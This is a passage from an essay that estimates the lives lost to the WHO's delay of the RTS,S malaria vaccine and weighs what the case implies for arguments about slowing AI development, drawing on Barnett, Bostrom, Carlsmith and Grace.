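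The WHO was less careful about informing parents. Health workers treated the vaccine as a routine one and took a child's presence at the clinic as consent. The bioethicist Charles Weijer told the BMJ that this was a "serious breach of international ethical standards" (Doshi, *WHO's malaria vaccine study represents a "serious breach of international ethical standards"*). The WHO replied that the pilots were a vaccine introduction, not research, which is hard to reconcile with their random assignment and their entry in a register of clinical trials. The training material it shared with the BMJ mentioned meningitis and cerebral malaria but not the deaths among girls, because the WHO considered the evidence too weak to call them even a potential risk. Yet it had held the vaccine back partly to investigate those deaths, and telling parents about them would have taken very little time.

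### What six years cost

Most of the delay came before anyone in the pilots was vaccinated. The WHO invited countries to apply in December 2015 and had chosen three by the following spring. Its ethics committee approved the study protocol in February 2018, and vaccination began in April 2019. Collecting the data took two years, and the review took about six months. According to the essay, setting up the pilots took four years because of the need to raise money and hire staff again.

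To estimate the harm from the delay, suppose the WHO had recommended RTS,S in late 2015, the rollout had started six years earlier, and R21 had arrived when it did. Supply would then have been the main limit. In 2023 the essay reported that 18 million doses had been allocated for the next few years. If spread over three years, that is 6 million doses a year, enough for 1.5 million children at four doses each. *Public health impact and cost-effectiveness of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (Penny, Verity and colleagues, 2016) compared four models and estimated that vaccinating 100,000 children would prevent 484 deaths over 15 years.

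That gives about 7,300 lives for each year of vaccination, a little over 1 percent of the 610,000 people malaria killed in 2024. Multiplying the disease's whole annual death toll by six would greatly overstate the number of deaths caused by the WHO's decision.

The pilots gave some children the vaccine during the wait. About 495,000 had received three doses by April 2021, which would save about 2,400 lives on the same assumptions. The last column below subtracts these lives.

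| Doses per year | Children per year | Lives saved per year of vaccination | Lives lost to a six-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 750,000 | 3,600 | 19,000 |
| 6 million | 1.5 million | 7,300 | 41,000 |
| 12 million | 3 million | 14,500 | 85,000 |

The top row allows for a slow start to production. The bottom row is possible because the delay itself reduced supply. GSK's Lode Schuerman said the company had to pause manufacturing when the WHO asked for pilots.

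The models add to the doubt because their estimates range from 189 to 859 deaths prevented per 100,000 children. At 6 million doses a year, the delay would have led to between 16,000 and 73,000 deaths. *Cost-effectiveness and public health impact of RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine in Malawi* (Ndeketa, Mategula and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate model and estimates about 700 deaths prevented per 100,000.

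The pilots suggest a lower figure. A 13 percent reduction in deaths implies that, among 1.07 million children who had three doses, the vaccine prevented about 830 deaths that local reporters would otherwise have recorded, or about 80 per 100,000. The full benefit must be larger, because reporters probably missed some deaths and many of the children had been vaccinated for only a year or two. But malaria kills mostly very young children, and the gap is wide enough that 484 looks optimistic.

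Part of this loss was avoidable even if the WHO was right to insist on pilots. Had donors and researchers prepared the pilots while the phase 3 trial was finishing, vaccination could perhaps have begun in early 2017. Avoiding that two-year delay would have saved about 14,500 lives at 6 million doses a year, with no loss of evidence.

### How likely did the harm have to be?

Waiting could still have saved lives on balance if the vaccine really did kill girls. Take 100,000 vaccinated children, half of them girls. If the vaccine is safe, it saves 484 lives. If the trial's result for girls is real, about 570 more girls die, while the boys' half of the benefit saves about 240 lives, for a net loss of about 330. With *p* as the probability that the harm is real, vaccinating and waiting come out equal when

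484 × (1 − *p*) = 330 × *p*

which gives a *p* of about 59 percent. Below that, vaccinating saves more lives.

The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. Children outside the trial die more often than those in it, so a doubled risk would kill more of them. If their normal death rate were twice the trial's, the threshold would fall to about 35 percent. If the vaccine also saved only 189 lives per 100,000, the threshold would be 15 percent.

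But the WHO could also have recommended the vaccine, watched for harm, and stopped if it found any. A reader of the Works in Progress essay asked Dattani about a similar option. If the harm had come to light after two years, as it would have in the pilots, six years of benefit would weigh against two years of harm. The threshold would then rise to about 80 percent, or 35 percent on the most pessimistic assumptions above.

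Detecting the harm would have required unvaccinated areas for comparison, and there would have been plenty because there wasn't enough vaccine for everyone. The pilot areas that got the vaccine had about 316,000 births a year, around a fifth of the number of children that 6 million doses could cover. The WHO could have randomised the order of a much larger rollout and learned the same things sooner.

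In 2015, something like a 10 to 20 percent probability that the vaccine was unsafe seems fair, which favours a monitored rollout under every set of assumptions here. The 6-in-10,000 figure from Klein and colleagues is how often a safe vaccine would produce such a gap, not the probability that the vaccine was safe. It also takes no account of how many other patterns researchers might have noticed. Earlier, smaller trials of RTS,S had shown no such excess, but the measles precedent made harm more plausible.

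The best argument for the WHO's caution is that wider use could have damaged trust in other vaccines. Christine Stabell Benn, a vaccine researcher who co-wrote both the 2016 and 2020 critiques, warned that if the vaccine proved to have caused the deaths, parents would learn that their daughters had been part of a huge experiment. They might then refuse other vaccines that save far more lives. Nobody has estimated that risk, and if it were large enough it could reverse the conclusion. Leaving that risk aside, the WHO seems to have been right to demand a randomised test but wrong to make nearly every other child wait for the answer.

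### Why R21 was faster

R21 began as Collins's doctoral project at Oxford, between 2010 and 2014. Collins started from the RTS,S patent, which was close to expiring. RTS,S contains so much extra hepatitis B protein that Collins described it as a very good hepatitis B vaccine and "not a terribly good malaria vaccine". Collins used newer ways of growing and purifying the protein to make particles without the surplus. The first batches were so dilute that the mice received about a tenth of the lowest dose that had worked for RTS,S, but that dose protected all of them. R21's adjuvant, Matrix-M, is also cheaper and easier to obtain than GSK's.

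Collins recalls that R21's efficacy in phase 3 was around 75 percent. The figure for RTS,S was about 56 percent over its first year in children of similar age. Collins warns that this doesn't prove R21 is better, because the trials took place at different times and in places where the use of bed nets and preventive drugs differed. A modelling study from Imperial College London estimates that R21 would prevent 630 to 650 deaths per 100,000 vaccinated children over 15 years (van Elsland, in *New malaria vaccine has substantial public health benefit*).

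Ghana and Nigeria licensed R21 after its phase 2 trials, without waiting for the WHO. The Works in Progress essay, published in September 2023, predicted that WHO approval would take several more years, but it came that October.

The evidence from RTS,S almost certainly helped R21. Because the two vaccines share a target, the pilots' reassuring safety results applied to R21 to some extent. The pilots had also shown that clinics could deliver a malaria vaccine and that a partly effective one was worth having. GSK had paid to bring several African trial sites up to standard, which Collins says benefited other vaccine developers.

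This could offset much of the harm from the delay. Since routine use began in 2024, UNICEF has delivered roughly 27 million doses of malaria vaccine a year, enough for nearly 7 million children. At 630 deaths prevented per 100,000 children, a year's doses would prevent about 42,000 deaths. If the pilots spared R21 even one year of extra studies, they may have saved about as many people as died because of the wait for RTS,S.

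That is a reason to value the pilots' data, but a randomised rollout of RTS,S could have produced the same data while reaching more children. The WHO took a similar approach with R21. Its *Safety of R21/Matrix-M Malaria vaccine* reports that the WHO's vaccine safety committee asked for coordinated monitoring of deaths, severe malaria and fever-related seizures while countries were already introducing the vaccine.

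## Does the malaria vaccine show that slowing AI would cost lives?

The Works in Progress essay never mentions AI, and the vaccine has hardly featured in published arguments about slowing AI. Most people who cite the delay are writing about global health, and some use it to ask whether donors should have funded vaccines instead of bed nets. *What is an Emergency?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues for a faster rollout. It compares two towns that each lose 1,000 people a month to the same disease, one that has always had the disease and one that has only just been struck. A vaccine would save as many lives in either town, but people are likely to call only the second an emergency.

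The same blind spot could affect decisions about AI. If a cure arrives late because governments slowed AI, the people who die waiting will die of familiar diseases such as heart disease, cancer and malaria, so few people will see them as victims of the delay.

### The argument for speed

The vaccine could support the argument that delays to medicine kill people, advanced AI would speed up medicine, and so delaying AI would kill people. The first premise is sound, since the wait for the RTS,S pilots led to thousands of deaths at least. The second is a prediction and is harder to judge.

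Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) makes one of the strongest arguments against slowing AI. Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks policy should rest on predictable effects, which for AI are faster medical progress and higher incomes for people alive today. He argues that anyone who fears extinction has to assume AI will be extraordinarily capable, and that such an AI could do as much good as harm. An AI that could build microscopic machines that kill everyone, for example, could also build ones that cure ageing. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

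The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing isn't safe either. In the paper's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability that it goes badly, launching it raises life expectancy when

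(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33 percent, and if it added two years, about 5 percent. The model also compares launching now with never launching, and it counts only people alive today. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research continues, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years after the AI exists but before its full release. Bostrom doesn't think the analysis can settle any policy by itself.

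### The argument for restraint

Katja Grace uses delayed medicine to make nearly the opposite point in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace argues that societies often give up valuable technologies, contrary to people who think slowing AI is hopeless because nobody does. One of the examples is medical research, where US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. The example doesn't justify the ban, but it shows that a government can hold back something very useful for decades.

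Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, made a longer case for restraint in 2026. Carlsmith accepts that delay does real harm, and criticises campaigners who would halt AI over a 1 percent risk without asking how fast the risk is falling. But if AI might kill everyone, safety researchers need time to prevent it, and Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would slow down by several years.

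This may not happen in practice. A slowdown could concentrate power in one government or give an authoritarian government time to catch up, and secret projects could continue. If the leading project paused, a project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years at recent rates of progress in algorithms.

### Caution or neglect?

For most of the vaccine's history, nobody deliberately held it back. Researchers lacked the science until the 1980s, and they were short of money from 1999 to 2009. An authority kept a finished vaccine from most children only between 2015 and 2021, in order to learn more about it. The case therefore offers six years of evidence about the effects of caution, and much more about the effects of a lack of urgency.

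Malaria vaccines had few paying customers, whereas Carlsmith describes the commercial and geopolitical incentives to develop AI as extreme. Someone can consistently think that the vaccine needed more money and that AI already has plenty.

The best reply is that missing a vaccine does a child the same harm whether the cause was a lack of money or a cautious regulator. That is true, but the cause still matters for predicting how a pause would end. When the WHO asked for pilots, GSK stopped production, and researchers had to raise money and hire staff again. AI companies would want to restart as soon as they could, so a pause in AI would probably be easier to end than the vaccine's pause was, and harder to enforce. The exception is a strict worldwide ban, which Bostrom worries could become permanent because no country would still be developing AI.

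The malaria vaccine is also a weak precedent for restraining AI because, unlike with AI, few people stood to profit from it. COVID-19 vaccines are a better precedent, since companies had to run large trials even though demand was enormous.

### Would faster discovery have helped?

AI could probably have sped up the early science. The temperature that researchers needed for the rodent parasite sat in published papers for 16 years, and a system that had read the whole literature might have pointed it out. AI might also have found a working formulation before 1997. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, a 2025 episode of their podcast, Dattani and Trefethen are fairly hopeful about this kind of work, which includes designing proteins and finding new uses for old drugs.

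Once researchers had a vaccine that worked, more intelligence would have helped less. They still had to find donors, equip trial sites and wait for children to catch malaria. Even a cheap and effective treatment may not reach the people who need it. Artemisinin, a malaria drug discovered in China around 1970, now costs pennies to make, yet many people still die of malaria without receiving it. Dattani and Trefethen explain that some patients live too far from a clinic, and others get fake or substandard pills. Dattani said no when asked whether AI would cure all disease within a decade. AI has improved a lot since then, but Dattani's objection was largely about trials, money and clinics, which have changed much less.

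Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has speculated that trials will take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo responds in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. But Amodei is partly right, because a very good drug needs less testing. The cancer drug Gleevec did so well in phase 2 that US regulators approved it before the phase 3 results were in. An early trial of the HIV drug AZT ended ahead of schedule after 19 people died in the placebo group and one in the treatment group.

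RTS,S needed a large trial partly because it was only moderately effective. Researchers would have been able to show sooner that a more effective vaccine worked. AI might also have found a blood marker of protection, which would have saved years. Researchers would still have had to check that the marker predicted real protection, and to test the vaccine in thousands of children to find rare side effects.

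Barnett's stronger reply is that general-purpose AI would make the whole economy more productive, including the industries that medicine relies on. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depend on large plants that liquefy helium. By the same reasoning, AI could help pay for trials and clinics as well as discover drugs. But growth doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend the money on the poor. Rich countries could already afford a full rollout of the malaria vaccines, yet the programme is still short of funds.

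Slow trials and poor delivery affect Bostrom's argument less than one might expect. In his model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence launches. If they stayed at today's level for another 20 years and only then fell, the limit would drop from 97 percent to about 95, because centuries of extra life outweigh a 20-year wait. The vaccine's history is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon eliminate most serious illness, but it is little evidence about whether AI will eventually let people live for centuries.

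### Can a mistake be undone?

If RTS,S had proved dangerous, the harm would have fallen on vaccinated children. Researchers would have seen it by comparing them with children in other areas, and the WHO could have stopped the vaccinations. An AI catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith fears could kill or disempower everyone, leaving no comparison group and no one able to stop it. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, so someone can think the WHO was too cautious about the vaccine and still want great caution about AI.

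Barnett replies that technologies become safe through use. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia improved because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Barnett thinks AI is improving in the same way, since models have become more reliable with each version.

RTS,S is an awkward example for this view. So many children in those areas die of other causes that ordinary use would probably not have revealed whether the vaccine was killing girls, and it took a randomised comparison to find out. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, either, the way engineers study a plane crash and build a better plane.

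### Weighing the delay

A simple formula sets the gain from delay against its cost. Delay pays if

*Δp* × *C* > *B* × *T*

The table explains the four terms, with invented values for a worked example.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value | Does the vaccine case help to estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Δp* | Reduction in the probability of catastrophe | 0.5 percentage points | No |
| *C* | Lives a catastrophe would cost | 8 billion | No |
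| *B* | Lives AI would save each year | 10 million | Yes |
| *T* | Years by which those benefits come later | 2 | Yes |

The left side is 0.005 × 8 billion, or 40 million lives. The right side is 10 million × 2, or 20 million, so this delay is worth it. The two sides would be equal if AI saved 20 million lives a year, or if the delay cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

The vaccine case mainly shows how easy it is to overestimate *B*. With the doses likely to have been available, RTS,S would have prevented only about 1 percent of malaria deaths a year during the wait, so attributing all of those deaths to the delay would be a mistake. People can make the same mistake on a larger scale when they argue about AI. Barnett writes that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented. But about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600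 million in a decade, so his figure would be too high even if AI prevented every death from its first day.

The case also suggests that *T* can differ from the length of the pause. If factories or budgets are the limit, a two-year delay in AI may make patients wait less than two extra years. They may wait more than two if the pause breaks up teams and closes production lines, as it did with RTS,S.

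Much of the disagreement about AI is over *Δp*, the amount by which delay would reduce the risk, and the malaria vaccine case can't settle it. Carlsmith points out that 60 million deaths a year is 0.75 percent of the world's population. Even if safe superintelligence would end all of them, a delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.75 percentage points a year to be worth it, and Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay could easily do that. Barnett thinks the risk is very low to begin with and that delay would hardly reduce it.

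Bostrom's models make waiting harder to justify because they give everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years of remaining life. Worldwide, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The difference matters for short delays. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and halves every year, Bostrom's basic formula recommends waiting about 2.6 years. With the real death rate, it recommends about 4.4 years.

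*C* is also in dispute. Carlsmith would count future generations, which makes extinction far worse than 8 billion deaths. Barnett answers that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so the loss would fall mainly on people alive today. His argument works only if that civilisation would be worth having.

### Other ways to save those lives

Governments worried about sick people waiting for AI can pay for better medicine directly, such as through advance market commitments or faster trials. The COVID-19 vaccine trials enrolled 30,000 to 40,000 people each and finished within a year, because public money let companies overlap the phases and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Dattani and Trefethen think a brilliant AI would give a lot of advice people already know, such as paying drug companies a yearly fee for new antibiotics so that they earn money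 even when doctors keep the drugs in reserve.

This kind of spending also reduces the number of lives lost by being careful with AI. In Bostrom's models, the best pause is longer if death rates fall before superintelligence arrives.

Developers could also concentrate on specialised medical AI, which is less likely to escape human control. Barnett doubts that this would achieve much, and thinks general-purpose agents will do far more for health than tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnett also thinks the same abilities make these agents both useful and dangerous. Barnett may well be right about ageing or cancer, but the argument is weaker for malaria, where more money for existing vaccines would save lives now.

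Staged release is the other idea that carries over from the vaccine. The WHO could have chosen a wider randomised rollout for RTS,S, and Carlsmith proposes something similar for AI, in which companies have to satisfy an independent body before each major step. Drug regulators are a precedent, since they approve medicines without making any. Carlsmith wants the rules to give companies a realistic way to get approval, so that restraint doesn't become a permanent ban. The vaccine's history suggests setting up the tests early, because organising the pilots took up much of the wait for them.

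Releasing a technology in stages works best when the harm from each stage is small enough to recover from. A health service can try a diagnostic AI in half its hospitals and compare the results. For a system that could escape human control, most of the evidence has to come before release, and it may be poor. The tests in Bostrom's model can usually identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent risk.
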